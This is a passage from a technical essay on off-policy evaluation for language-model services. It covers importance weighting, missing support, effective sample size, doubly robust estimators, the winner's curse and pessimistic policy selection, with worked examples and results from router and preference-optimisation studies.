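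Neither estimate of the candid policy's value shows that support is missing, but the average of the weights used to compute them does. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the expected average weight and the unsupported share of the policy's choices add up to 1. Here the average weight is 800/1,000 = 0.8, which correctly implies that 20% of the candid policy's choices have no support. Self-normalised IPS divides by this average, so a service that reports only the final estimate leaves out the evidence of missing support.

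The check works well here because the coin toss makes candid answers common. With 1,000 records, the average weight has a standard error of about 0.03, so 0.8 is clearly below 1. If the router had served candid answers to only 1% of the other requests, the standard error would be 0.28, and the service could not distinguish the gap of 0.2 from chance. The service would need about 32,000 records to reduce the standard error to 0.05.

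### Options served too rarely

The effective sample size measures how much information is left after weighting. It is the number of equally weighted records that would give about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If the weights average 1, this equals $n/(1+\operatorname{Var}(w))$.

In the earlier log of everyday and contested questions, 50 candid records had a weight of 10 and 450 had a weight of 1.11, so the effective sample size for the always-candid policy is 1,000²/5,556 = 180. If the router had served candid answers to 1% of everyday requests instead of 10%, five records would have had a weight of 100 each. The log would still contain 455 candid ratings, but its effective sample size would be only about 20. Clipping, which caps large weights, raises the effective sample size but introduces bias.

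Effective sample size does not show when options are missing from the log altogether, because it is calculated only from the weights of logged records. In the log with no candid answers about personal troubles, it is 800²/1,600 = 400, which looks adequate. A service should therefore check the average weight as well.

### When the options are responses

A new model has no records in the log. If the log identifies each option by model name, every weight for the new model is 0, so IPS gives 0 and self-normalised IPS gives 0/0.

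A service can try to get around this by treating the text of the response as the option. The new model might have written some of the logged answers itself, and the service can compute how likely it was to do so. The weight is then a product over the tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model writes one at a time:

$$w(x,a) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})}{\pi_0(a_t \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})}$$

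Weights on whole responses can vary far more than weights on a choice among a few models. If a router gives each of its three models at least a 10% chance, no weight can exceed 10. But if the new model makes every token of a 300-token answer 5% more likely than the old one did, the weight is $1.05^{300}$, or about 2.3 million. If it makes every token 5% less likely, the weight is about 0.0000002.

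Support can formally hold, because a language model that samples from its full distribution gives every possible text some probability. It can fail if the service discards unlikely tokens during sampling, which is a common setting. Even when support holds, the estimate may need more records than the service can collect. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that, under fairly general conditions, the required number is roughly $e^{D}$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the weight over responses that the new policy would write. If the new policy typically gives each token in those responses 5% more probability than the logging policy did, then $D$ for a 300-token response is 300 × ln 1.05 ≈ 14.6, and the service needs about 2.3 million records. Doubling the length of the responses squares that number, to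 about 5 trillion.

Reaching this threshold does not guarantee a precise estimate. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) points out that the divergence averages the logarithms of the weights, which dampens the influence of rare, very large ones. The variance of the estimate can be infinite when the threshold is finite. Above the threshold, part of the theorem's error bound shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving that part takes 16 times as much data.

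When the log is well below the threshold size, the average weight is usually far less than 1, so a log that is too small can look like one with missing support. Self-normalising hides this problem too. Chatterjee and Diaconis construct an outcome that is 1 for responses the new policy would seldom write and 0 for the rest. Its true average is close to zero, but with too few samples the self-normalised estimate is almost always exactly 1, because the log contains only responses the new policy would seldom write.

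### Thirteen estimators on arena prompts

Landesberg and Narayan tested how much this matters for real language models in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. They took 5,000 opening prompts from Chatbot Arena and kept the 4,961 for which they could compute every probability they needed. Five policies answered every prompt. The logging policy was Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B with a standard instruction to be helpful. A clone used the same model and instruction with a different random seed. A third policy used the larger Llama 3.1 405B. A fourth told the 70B model to imagine parallel universes and pick the answer that would most improve the user's life, and a fifth told it to confuse and mislead the user.

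GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and its scores were treated as the truth. A much cheaper model, GPT-4.1 nano, also scored every answer. Most of the estimators used GPT-4.1 nano's scores, adjusted to match GPT-5's on a sample, and a separate audit checked whether the adjustment held for each policy. The researchers compared 13 estimators across different sample sizes, shares of GPT-5 scores and random seeds, in 16,250 runs.

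The "direct" method in this study differs from the direct method described earlier. It averages the scores of fresh answers generated by the new policy, so it needs neither logged answers nor weights. The doubly robust estimators also use fresh answers and add a weighted correction from the log.

| Estimator | Answers used | Policy pairs ordered correctly | Best policy identified |
|---|---|---|---|
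| Self-normalised IPS | logged | 38.3% | 8.7% |
| IPS with stabilised weights | logged | 47.1% | 19.0% |
| DR with raw weights | logged and fresh | 78.3% | 46.3% |
| DR with stabilised weights, adjusted for length | logged and fresh | 94.1% | 87.7% |
| Direct, unadjusted cheap scores | fresh | 90.9% | 79.6% |
| Direct, adjusted for length | fresh | 94.4% | 89.5% |

Neither method that relied on logged answers beat chance, since guessing would order half the pairs correctly and find the best of five policies 20% of the time. Four of the ten pairs include the deliberately misleading policy, so an estimator that always ranked it last and ordered the others at random would get 70% of pairs right on average. The methods based on logged answers therefore seem to have been unreliable even at identifying the misleading policy.

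Fresh answers account for most of the difference, since the direct method reached 90.9% without adjusting the cheap scores. The doubly robust estimator did about as well as the direct method only when its weights were stabilised. With raw weights, the correction from the log added enough noise to lower it to 78.3%.

The 94.4% figure measures agreement with GPT-5's ranking of the policies, because no human supplied the reference scores. The prompts came from arena visitors, but the comparison did not use their votes. The poor results for weighting are still informative, because every estimator had to recover the same ranking.

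### Why a high effective sample size did not help

With raw weights, the effective sample size was below 1% of the log for every policy except the clone. At 0.6%, nearly 5,000 answers provide about as much information as 30. Stabilising the weights raised the effective sample size to more than 80% of the log, but the resulting estimator still ordered fewer than half the pairs correctly.

Landesberg and Narayan's method of stabilising the weights probably explains this. They replaced the raw weights with two step functions that depend only on the cheap judge's score, one rising and one falling. They then blended the two, optionally with a constant weight of 1, to reduce the variance. By default, the procedure also caps the variance of the weights at 1. Since the effective sample size is $n/(1+\operatorname{Var}(w))$, that cap alone keeps it at or above 50% of $n$, whether or not the two policies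 write similar answers.

As the weights get closer to 1, every policy's estimate gets closer to the logging policy's own average score. This would also explain why stabilised IPS had a typical error of only 0.025, nearly as small as the direct method's 0.022, but failed to rank the policies. Landesberg and Narayan left the misleading policy out of the error calculation, and the other policies seem to have had similar values of around 0.75. Giving them all nearly the same estimate produces small errors but does little to identify the best one.

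The clone shows that the raw weights were also wrong. It is identical to the logging policy, so every weight should be 1 and the effective sample size should be 100%, but it was 26%. To calculate the weights, the researchers fed finished answers back into each model and recorded the probability of every token. Small inconsistencies in the hosting service's calculations accumulate over a long answer. Independent random errors of about 7% per token would reduce the effective sample size to 26% for 300-token answers. At the time of the study, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not let users calculate the token probabilities of a finished answer with their chat models.

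Landesberg and Narayan give a second reason for the failure, which they call coverage-limited efficiency. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be a region containing responses typical of the new policy. A share $\alpha$ of the new policy's responses and a share $\beta$ of the logging policy's fall inside it. They prove that the standard error of an IPS estimate is at least

$$\frac{\sigma_{\mathcal{T}}\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}}\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$$

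Here $\sigma_{\mathcal{T}}$ is the smallest amount of noise in the ratings within the region. $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two policies distribute their responses there, and is zero when the distributions are identical. The bound can be large because the log contains little data from the region, which makes $\beta$ small, or because the two policies favour different responses inside it.

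Landesberg and Narayan mainly emphasise the first possibility. They report that $\beta$ was between 0.19 and 0.49 for the three policies that differed from the logging policy, and that the bound inflated the standard error by factors of 24 to 61. But the coverage term is only $\alpha/\sqrt{\beta}$. If the region contains 90% of the new policy's responses, it contributes the following:

| Policy | Coverage $\beta$ | Reported inflation | Due to coverage | Remaining factor |
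|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 0.80 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Parallel-universe instruction | 0.49 | 60.5 | 1.3 | 47 |
| Misleading instruction | 0.26 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 21 |
| Larger model | 0.19 | 23.8 | 2.1 | 12 |

Low coverage thus inflates the error by a factor of only about 1.3 to 2.1 for these three policies, or at most 2.3 if the region contains all of the new policy's responses. Inflation is largest for the policy with the best coverage and smallest for the one with the worst. Most of it must come from the $\chi^2$ term, which depends on the same probabilities that were unreliable for the clone. The clone's true $\chi^2$ is zero, yet its remaining factor is 1.9, so errors in the probabilities alone can inflate the bound. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot cleanly separate these errors from a real lack of overlap.

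The bound also applies to true importance weights, and it can help explain why IPS with raw weights failed. Stabilised weights can go below the bound because they accept bias to reduce variance. The bound also does not limit an estimator that successfully predicts scores for answers missing from the log.

A simulation in the same study gives better evidence that poor overlap is itself a problem, because the weights were exact. Two artificial policies generated sequences of 25 to 400 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000. When the policies differed by a medium or large amount, coverage fell from above 0.8 at 25 tokens to below 0.01 at 400, and the typical error of IPS rose from about 0.02 to 0.5, while that of the direct method stayed at about 0.01. When the policies differed only slightly, coverage remained above 0.7 beyond 100 tokens.

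Landesberg and Narayan recommend relying on logged answers only when coverage is at least 0.7. A service should not use that rule alone, because coverage predicted the reported inflation so poorly. It can also run a clone of its logging policy through the same calculation. If the clone's effective sample size is far below 100%, the probabilities are too inaccurate to evaluate any other policy.

### Restricting the policy

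When support is missing, a service can change the policy it wants to evaluate. In the personal-troubles example, it could evaluate a policy that stays deferential on those requests and answers candidly on all others. The log supports every part of this policy, whose value is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.78. That is higher than the value of both the old router (0.74) and the always-candid policy (0.68). This approach needs no assumption about the missing ratings, but it does not estimate the value of the always-candid policy, which was the original question.

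The service could also evaluate candid answers only on requests where the router sometimes served them. The result is 0.80, the same figure that self-normalised IPS gave. That estimate is misleading only if someone reads it as applying to all requests.

A gentler change is to raise the odds of an option wherever the logging policy sometimes used it. Doubling the odds of a candid answer would raise its probability from one half to two thirds where the logging policy tossed a coin, and leave it at zero for personal troubles. *DOLCE* (2025), which surveys such methods, notes that they can be useful but do not evaluate the original target policy.

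Restriction prevents the service from discovering that an option works well where its old router never tried it. Sachdeva and colleagues saw signs of this when they turned an image-classification dataset and a credit-card fraud dataset into logs and removed every option with a propensity below 1%. Policies limited to the remaining options did poorly, probably because the best options were often among those removed. These policies also take extra computation to run, because the service has to work out for each new request what its old router might have served.

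In experiments, allowing a policy to make a small share of unsupported choices gave better results. The service can estimate this share as 1 minus the average weight and reject any policy that exceeds a limit. With ratings from 0 to 1 and a limit of 5%, missing support can lower an IPS estimate by at most 0.05. This method does not need an outcome model. When the researchers hid some of the outcome model's inputs, the doubly robust estimator got substantially worse, while the limit worked as well as before.

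### Reporting a range or extrapolating

A service that does not want to change the policy can report a range for its value instead of a single number. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split a policy's value into a part that the log identifies and a part that it does not. For the always-candid policy, the identified part is 0.64. The other 20% of requests could add anything from 0 to 0.20, so the value lies between 0.64 and 0.84. This range assumes only that ratings stay between 0 and 1. The old router's value of 0.74 is inside the range, so the log does not show which policy is better, and the service should abstain. If the router's value were 0.60, below the whole range, the log would justify switching.

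Khan and colleagues narrow the range by assuming that similar requests get similar average ratings. Let $d(x, x_i)$ be the distance between an uncovered request $x$ and a covered one $x_i$, and let $L$ be the most that the average rating can change per unit of distance. The lowest possible average rating of option $a$ for $x$ is then

$$\max_i \big[\hat q(x_i,a) - L\,d(x,x_i)\big]$$

The upper limit is the minimum of the same expression with a plus sign. Suppose the closest covered requests are complaints about work, where candid answers get 40% approval, and the analyst assumes that approval on personal troubles differs from this by at most 25 percentage points. Approval on personal troubles is then between 15% and 65%, and the policy's value is between 0.67 and 0.77. An analyst who allowed only 10 points would get a range of 0.70 to 0.74, which excludes the true value of 0.68.

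The log does not determine the right $L$, so Khan and colleagues suggest trying several values to see how the conclusion changes. The assumption is most doubtful when engineers excluded an option for some requests because they expected it to fail on them, since approval may then drop sharply where the log's coverage ends.

Extrapolating with an outcome model gives a single number but requires the stronger assumption that the pattern the model learned from covered requests continues in the gap. A model that ignores the topic would predict 80% approval for candid answers about personal troubles and estimate the policy's value as 0.80. A model that learned that approval falls as requests become more personal might predict 20% and estimate the value as 0.68. The log contains no ratings that could show which model is right. Adding weights to make the estimator doubly robust does not help, because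 the correction has no records to use in the gap and leaves all of the outcome model's error there in the estimate.

Flexible machine learning does not remove the need for such an assumption. Zivich and colleagues used a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to estimate propensities for their table with the missing group. Whether the forest used information from other groups depended on the minimum number of people the analyst required in each final branch of a tree. With a minimum of ten, the forest gave usable propensities similar to those of a simple logistic model. With a minimum of five, it could estimate that the missing group had no chance of going untreated, and the weighted estimate then required division by zero.

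For a new model, restriction leaves nothing to evaluate, and the range covers the entire rating scale. Similarity between requests can't narrow the range, because the log has no ratings of that model on any request. The service can extrapolate from other models, as RouteLLM did when it grouped models into tiers and treated votes for one model as evidence about the others in its tier. This assumes that the new model succeeds and fails on the same kinds of query as the others in its tier, and similar overall leaderboard scores do not establish that.

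## Variance, and picking the policy that looks best

A log can include every choice a new policy would make and still have too few records of those choices for a precise estimate. A single policy's estimate may be too high or too low. But services typically compare many policies and keep the one with the highest estimate, and that estimate is usually too high because this selection favors policies whose errors happened to be upward.

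### How noisy the estimates are

Take a policy that always serves the same option. The logging policy serves that option with propensity $p$, and users approve of it at rate $q$. A record contributes $1/p$ to the IPS sum if the router served the option and the user approved, which happens with probability $pq$. Otherwise it contributes 0. The contribution averages $q$ and its square averages $q/p$, so its variance is $q/p - q^2$. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is then

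$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{q}{p} - q^2\right)}$$

The same argument for any other policy gives a variance of $\big(\mathbb{E}[w^2Y^2] - V(\pi)^2\big)/n$. With 10,000 records and a true approval rate of 0.7, the standard errors are:

| Propensity | Expected records of the option | Standard error of IPS | Standard error of the option's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 0.010 | 0.006 |
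| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.026 | 0.014 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.083 | 0.046 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.264 | 0.145 |

In the last column, all requests are alike, so nothing needs correcting. IPS does worse than the plain average because it divides by the expected number of records, even when the router happened to serve the option more or less often than expected. Self-normalised IPS divides by the actual number, so here it does as well as the plain average. Neither method can remove the noise that comes from having only 100 ratings.

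### What an outcome model does to the variance

Suppose an analyst adds an outcome model that predicts $\hat q$ where the true rate is $q$. With correct propensities, the variance of the doubly robust estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{p} + (\hat q - q)^2\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)\right]$$

The left-hand term comes from the ratings, and no outcome model can remove it. The right-hand term comes from the model's error. Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2016), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, point out that IPS is the special case in which the model always predicts zero, so even a moderately good model improves on it. At a propensity of 0.01, a perfect prediction lowers the standard error from 0.083 to 0.046, and a crude guess of 0.5 lowers it to 0.050.

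The formula also shows that, for a policy that serves one option, DR is noisier than IPS if the prediction is more than twice the true rate, since the prediction is then further from the truth than zero is. Suppose users approve of an option only 10% of the time, but the model has learned from more popular options and predicts 70%. At a propensity of 0.01, the standard error is 0.032 for IPS and 0.067 for DR.

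DR compares less favourably with the direct method. A fixed prediction of 0.65 for an option with a true rate of 0.70 is always wrong by 0.05, but it has no variance. Correcting it with 10,000 records gives a standard error of 0.046, which is barely better than the original error of 0.05. With 1,000 records the standard error is 0.146, so the correction increases the typical error. The raw-weight correction that made rankings worse in *Causal Judge Evaluation* is a more extreme case of variance outweighing the reduction in bias.

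### Capping weights and switching to a model

An analyst can accept some bias to reduce the variance, for example by clipping weights at a limit $M$. Wang and colleagues instead propose using IPS or DR where the weight is below a threshold and the outcome model's prediction where it is above.

Suppose the target policy's choices have a propensity of 0.5 on 95% of requests and 0.01 on the other 5%, and users approve of them 70% of the time throughout. Clipping at 10 shrinks the largest weights from 100 to 10. It therefore counts only a tenth of the approval on the rare requests, which lowers the estimate by 0.0315 on average. Switching to a model that predicts 0.6 on those requests lowers it by only 0.005. Combining bias and variance gives these typical errors:

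| Method | 1,000 records | 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| IPS | 0.066 | 0.021 |
| Clipped at 10 | 0.044 | 0.033 |
| Switching, model predicts 0.6 | 0.030 | 0.011 |

Clipping helps with the small log and hurts with the large one, because more data reduces variance but not the bias that clipping introduces. A limit that suits the current log may therefore be too low once the log has grown.

Switching does well in both columns because the model is nearly right. An analyst can't check this on the rare requests, so Wang and colleagues choose the threshold that minimizes the estimated variance plus the square of the largest bias the model could cause if its predictions were as wrong as the rating scale allows. In the example, that bias is 0.05. Given the true variance, their rule would switch at 1,000 records but keep IPS at 10,000, although switching would still halve the error. In their tests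 on ten classification datasets, a version that combined switching with DR did better overall than IPS, DR, the direct method and two ways of limiting weights. *Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Su, Srinath and Krishnamurthy, 2020) gives a general procedure for choosing among estimators and proves that its error is within a constant factor of the best choice's.

However, a variance estimated from the log can be much too low when the log is missing the rare records that contribute most of the variance. In the example, the router serves the rare option about once in 2,000 records, so 61% of logs with 1,000 records don't contain it. In those logs, the estimated standard error of IPS is about 0.030, less than half the true 0.066.

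Wang and colleagues also prove that if requests rarely repeat and the analyst has no outcome model known to be consistent, no estimator can beat IPS in the worst case by more than a constant factor. The constant in their proof is 700, so the result still allows large improvements. Requests to a chat service are mostly unique, so a service that wants to do much better than IPS has to rely on its outcome model being at least roughly right.

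### The best of a hundred

Suppose a router chooses uniformly among 100 profiles, and users approve of each one 70% of the time. For each profile, the service uses IPS on the same 10,000 records to evaluate the policy that always serves that profile. Every estimate is unbiased, with a standard error of 0.083. The errors are almost independent, because each record counts toward only one policy's estimate.

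The highest of 100 independent normal errors averages 2.5 standard errors, so the best-looking policy is expected to score about 0.70 + 2.5 × 0.083 = 0.91. If a service switches to that policy, its operators will expect approval to rise by 21 percentage points and will see no change. With ten policies the winner's expected score is 0.83, and with a thousand it is 0.97. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Selecting the policy with the highest score causes the overestimate, even though the estimator is right on average for every policy and nothing is wrong with the propensities, the support or the ratings.

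If policies make mostly the same choices, their estimated values share most of their errors, so the highest estimate is less inflated. But training a neural network to maximise an estimated value amounts to searching a very large set of policies, including some that fit chance patterns in the log.

In this example all the profiles are equally good, so the service loses only an accurate forecast. It loses more when the policies differ both in quality and in how precisely they are estimated. Suppose the router serves a "main" profile half the time and splits the rest evenly among 50 others, giving each a propensity of 0.01. Users approve of the main profile 75% of the time and of the others 70%. The estimate for the main profile will be close to 0.75, but the highest estimate among the other 50 will be about 0.89. The service will almost always replace its best profile with a worse one, because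 the estimates for the rarely served profiles are much noisier.

### A held-out split

The simplest protection is to choose the policy on one part of the log and evaluate it on another. Luck in the first part doesn't carry over to the second, so the second estimate is unbiased. If the service with 100 equal profiles splits its log in half, the winner will score nearly 1.00 on the first half, where estimates are noisier than on the whole log, and will average 0.70 on the second.

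The split corrects the forecast but doesn't improve the choice. The service with the main profile would still pick one of the 50 worse policies. It would then estimate that policy's value at around 0.70, with a standard error of 0.118, which is too imprecise to show that the choice was a mistake. Reusing the held-out records also weakens the protection they give. If the service rejects the winner, tries the runner-up on the same records and continues until something scores well, it is selecting on those records too.

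### Penalising uncertain estimates

Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, change the choice itself. They start from the observation that IPS estimates a policy similar to the logging policy precisely and a very different one poorly, so comparing the raw estimates is unfair. Written for ratings, where higher is better, their method picks the policy that maximises

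$$\hat V_M(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\frac{\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(\pi)}{n}}$$

Here $\hat V_M$ is IPS with weights clipped at $M$, and the square root is its estimated standard error. A policy with a noisier estimate needs a higher estimated value to be chosen. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives ordinary IPS.

As with plain IPS, the rating scale matters because choices missing from the log count as zero. If zero is the best possible rating, a policy that avoids every choice in the log gets the highest possible estimate, with no variance. The worst outcome should therefore score zero, which also reduces the harm from the blind spot described above.

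The penalty comes from a bound that holds for all candidate policies at once. The bound subtracts $\sqrt{18Q}$ standard errors and a term proportional to $MQ/n$ from a policy's estimated value. $Q$ grows with the logarithm of the number of distinguishable policies, so it accounts for the size of the search. *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, a 2018 paper that builds on this work, notes that when the variance is small enough, the bound tightens at a rate of $1/n$ instead of the usual $1/\sqrt n$.

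The bound is far too loose to use literally, though. For the 51 profiles above, at 95% confidence, it subtracts about 13 standard errors and then another 1.4, which puts every profile's guaranteed approval rate below zero. Swaminathan and Joachims use it as a guide to the penalty's form and choose $\lambda$ by testing several values on a quarter of the log.

They tested the method on four datasets in which each item can have several labels. A logging policy trained on 5% of the data guessed the labels, and the log recorded only how many guesses were wrong. The table shows the average number of wrong labels per item, using their batch optimiser:

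| Dataset | Logging policy | IPS | IPS with variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 1.543 | 1.193 | 1.168 |
| Yeast | 5.547 | 4.635 | 4.480 |
| TMC | 3.445 | 2.808 | 2.197 |
| LYRL | 1.463 | 0.921 | 0.918 |

The penalty helped on every dataset, but on three of the four, IPS alone achieved at least 85% of the improvement. The penalty mattered more when the optimiser was less reliable. With a stochastic optimiser on Scene, IPS reached 1.519, barely better than the logging policy, while the penalised version reached 1.143.

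### Choosing by a lower bound

The variance penalty is one way of choosing the policy whose value is highest on a cautious estimate, an approach that researchers call pessimism. The reason it works takes only a few lines. Let $u(\pi)$ be a margin of error, wide enough that every candidate's estimate is within $u(\pi)$ of its true value. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest lower bound $\hat V - u$, and let $\pi^*$ be the best candidate. Then

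$$V(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat V(\hat\pi) - u(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat V(\pi^*) - u(\pi^*) \;\ge\; V(\pi^*) - 2u(\pi^*)$$

The regret is therefore at most $2u(\pi^*)$. This bound depends only on how precisely the best policy's value can be estimated from the log, however noisy the other estimates are. If a service instead picks the policy with the highest raw estimate, the bound is $u(\pi^*) + u(\hat\pi)$, which can be very large because that policy's estimate is often among the noisiest.

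The margin has to grow with the number of candidates. Suppose the service knows the standard errors and subtracts two of them from each estimate for the main profile and its 50 rivals. One of the worse profiles still wins more than a third of the time, because at least one of the 50 rivals is quite likely to be overestimated by more than two standard errors. Subtracting 3.1 standard errors, which gives 95% confidence for all 51 profiles together, reduces that to a few percent.

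### Caution and the old policy

One objection to pessimism is that it favours whatever the service already does. Every importance weight for the old policy is 1, so its estimate is usually the most precise. Suppose a neglected profile with a propensity of 0.01 would get 80% approval, compared with the main profile's 75%. With 10,000 records, its estimate minus two standard errors is typically about 0.62, while the main profile's is about 0.73. The service therefore keeps the main profile. Users who would have liked the other one rarely get it, and the service continues to collect almost no evidence about it.

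Swaminathan and Joachims' experiments show that a pessimistic method can still improve on the logging policy. They trained logging policies on between 1% and 100% of the data, and their method always found a policy at least as good as the logging policy. The improvement was larger when the logging policy was more random. When the logging policy was almost deterministic, the method reproduced its most likely choices, which is about the best possible with a log that contains almost no alternatives.

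The stronger reply is that a lower bound should decide what to serve to everyone, not what to try. A profile with a low lower bound and a high upper bound is a good candidate for a trial. At a propensity of 0.01, the service would need about 127,000 records before the neglected profile's lower bound typically passed 0.75, but only about 1,500 if a trial gave that profile half the traffic. This answers the objection for services that run such trials, but not for those that learn from old logs alone.

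### Minimising regret in a router

Tsiourvas and colleagues, whose use of DR scores to fill in the missing models' results came up earlier, train a router to minimise regret directly. For a router $f$ that picks a model for each query $x$, regret is

$$\text{Regret}(f) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[Y(a^*_x) - Y(f(x))\big]$$

where $a^*_x$ is the best model for that query and $Y$ is quality minus a cost weight $\lambda$ times the cost. (This $\lambda$ has nothing to do with the variance penalty.) The usual alternative predicts each model's quality and cost, then picks the best combination, and small errors in the predictions can add up to a bad choice.

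Training a neural network requires an objective that changes smoothly, which a choice of one model does not. Tsiourvas and colleagues therefore let the router assign probabilities to the models, using a softmax function that turns scores into positive numbers summing to 1. They minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\max_a \hat Y_i(a) - \sum_a \pi_f(a \mid x_i)\,\hat Y_i(a)\Big)$$

where $\hat Y_i(a)$ is the DR score of model $a$ on query $i$. They also tried a classification version, which labels each query with its highest-scoring model and trains the router to predict the label.

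The maximum in this formula doesn't depend on the router, so minimising the regret is the same as maximising the DR estimate of the router's own value, and the winner's curse applies fully. In the classification version, luck can decide the label for a single query. Suppose the outcome model predicts 0.7 for every model and the logged model had a propensity of 0.08. If the logged model answered correctly, its score is 0.7 + 0.3/0.08 = 4.45. If it answered incorrectly, the score is 0.7 − 0.7/0.08 = −8.05. The other models stay at 0.7, so the label mostly reflects whether the logged model got this question right. The softmax version averages such scores over many similar queries, which may be why it usually did better. Tsiourvas and colleagues also clip extreme scores and stop training when regret on validation data stops improving.

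### Testing the router's results

They tested the routers on two public collections, RouterBench (11 models) and SPROUT (13 models and 44,241 prompts), which record how every model did on every prompt. To imitate a log, they kept one model's result per prompt and hid the rest. With a cost weight of zero, utility is simply quality on a scale of 0 to 100. The averages over ten trials on SPROUT, with prompts encoded by the language model BERT, were:

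| Training method | Utility |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected baseline | 66.9 |
| Regress-and-compare | 83.3 |
| Regression on DR scores | 83.5 |
| Regret, classification version | 84.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 84.5 |
| Regret, softmax version | 85.0 |
| All outcomes known | 86.0 |

The full method came within one point of a router trained on every model's results, using a thirteenth of the information. But regress-and-compare, which fits an outcome model for each language model and picks the language model with the highest prediction, accounted for 16.5 of the 18.1 points gained over the baseline. DR scores added 0.2 points, and the softmax regret objective added 1.4. A nearest-neighbour method, which predicts from the most similar logged prompts, came within half a point of the full method without either. Tsiourvas and colleagues give a similar breakdown, crediting causal correction with 10 to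 15 points of routing accuracy and end-to-end training with 1 to 3.

It is less clear that causal correction caused the large first step. Their description of regress-and-compare mentions no propensity weights, so it appears to be the direct method. At a cost weight of zero, the baseline also predicts each model's quality from the same log and picks the best. The baseline's utility on RouterBench fell from 66.5 to 50.2 when the researchers encoded the prompts with a small Llama model instead of BERT, so something other than selection bias must affect it strongly. With the Llama encoding, the softmax method scored 77.6, slightly above the 77.1 of the router trained on all the outcomes. Extra information can't have made that router worse, so differences in training must account for at least a few tenths of a point. *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on choosing prompts,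 gives a cleaner comparison. With the same architecture and search method, a causally corrected model reached 82% on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, compared with 80% for an ordinary predictive model.

The simulated logs were also easy for every method to work with. The researchers chose the logged model with probability proportional to $e^{\text{accuracy}}$. If accuracy lies between 0 and 1, then with 13 models every propensity is between $1/(1+12e) \approx 0.03$ and $e/(e+12) \approx 0.18$, so no weight for a single-choice router could exceed 34. A deployed router that sends nearly all hard queries to one model would give the other models much smaller propensities on those queries, and the weights could be much larger.

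The logs have hidden confounding that the method doesn't allow for, because the logging probability depended on how well each model actually did on the prompt, which the router's inputs may not reveal. Among prompts that look the same to the router, a model is about $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely to be logged when it answers correctly as when it answers incorrectly. A model that is right 70% of the time would therefore look right about 86% of the time in the log, and one that is right 90% of the time would look right about 96% of the time. This keeps the models in the right order, so it does little damage when cost doesn't matter. But it halves the gap between them, from 20 points to 10. If the better model's extra cost were worth 15 points, it would be the right choice, but the log would make the cheaper model look preferable.

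Results at higher cost weights are more mixed. On RouterBench with BERT, the softmax method fell below regress-and-compare at cost weights of 500 and above, scoring 47.6 against 50.2 at 1,000. On SPROUT, it scored 73.89 in all ten trials at a cost weight of 200. Each trial used a new log and a newly trained router, so most likely every router sent every test prompt to the same model. That score still beat regress-and-compare's 72.4, which suggests that always using one well-chosen model can be better than choosing separately for each query on noisy evidence.

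Users differ in how much they care about cost, and training a router for every cost weight would be impractical. Tsiourvas and colleagues trained routers at a few weights and used a small network to interpolate between neighbours. This is reasonable because utility changes linearly with the weight, so the best model for a query changes only at a few points. On SPROUT, the interpolated router did about as well at weights left out of training as routers trained for those weights. At a weight of 700, for example, it scored 61.5, compared with 62.0 for the router trained at that weight.

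### Causal preference optimisation

The same estimators can train the language model itself. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, did this with datasets in which each reader rated one text. Their method, causal preference optimisation (CPO), adjusts a language model $f$ to maximise the IPS estimate

$$\hat V(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{P_f(x_i)}{P_R(x_i)}\,y_i$$

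where $x_i$ is a text, $P_f$ is the model's probability of writing it, and $P_R$ is the probability that the experiment assigned it to a reader. Because the experimenters assigned texts at random, readers' tastes could not affect what they read. A doubly robust version, DR-CPO, adds an outcome model's predictions for new texts.

Lin and colleagues prove that DR-CPO has lower variance than CPO if the outcome model predicts better than a constant would and the new texts far outnumber the rated ones, since sampling new texts adds noise. Their results fit this. DR-CPO did better than CPO at producing less hateful comments, where the outcome is fairly easy to predict, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. CPO did better on texts about the Hong Kong protests, where readers' support on a scale of 0 to 100 was hard to predict.

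They also trained the outcome model on Hong Kong ratings with the sign reversed. A method that relied on the outcome model alone became significantly worse, while DR-CPO improved, which they don't explain. This is a demanding test of robustness to a bad outcome model, but the weighted part of DR-CPO still used properly randomised data. GPT-4 judged the results, and its agreement with human readers was only 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The readers agreed with each other even less, at 0.17.

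Random assignment removes confounding, but it doesn't ensure that every text has a positive probability of being shown. If the experimenters drew texts evenly from a fixed collection, $P_R$ is zero for every text outside it, including almost everything the language model would write. In practice, Lin and colleagues estimated $P_R$ with a language model fine-tuned on the collection. This gives new texts some probability, but the propensities are then estimated rather than known, and the guarantee that comes with known propensities is lost.

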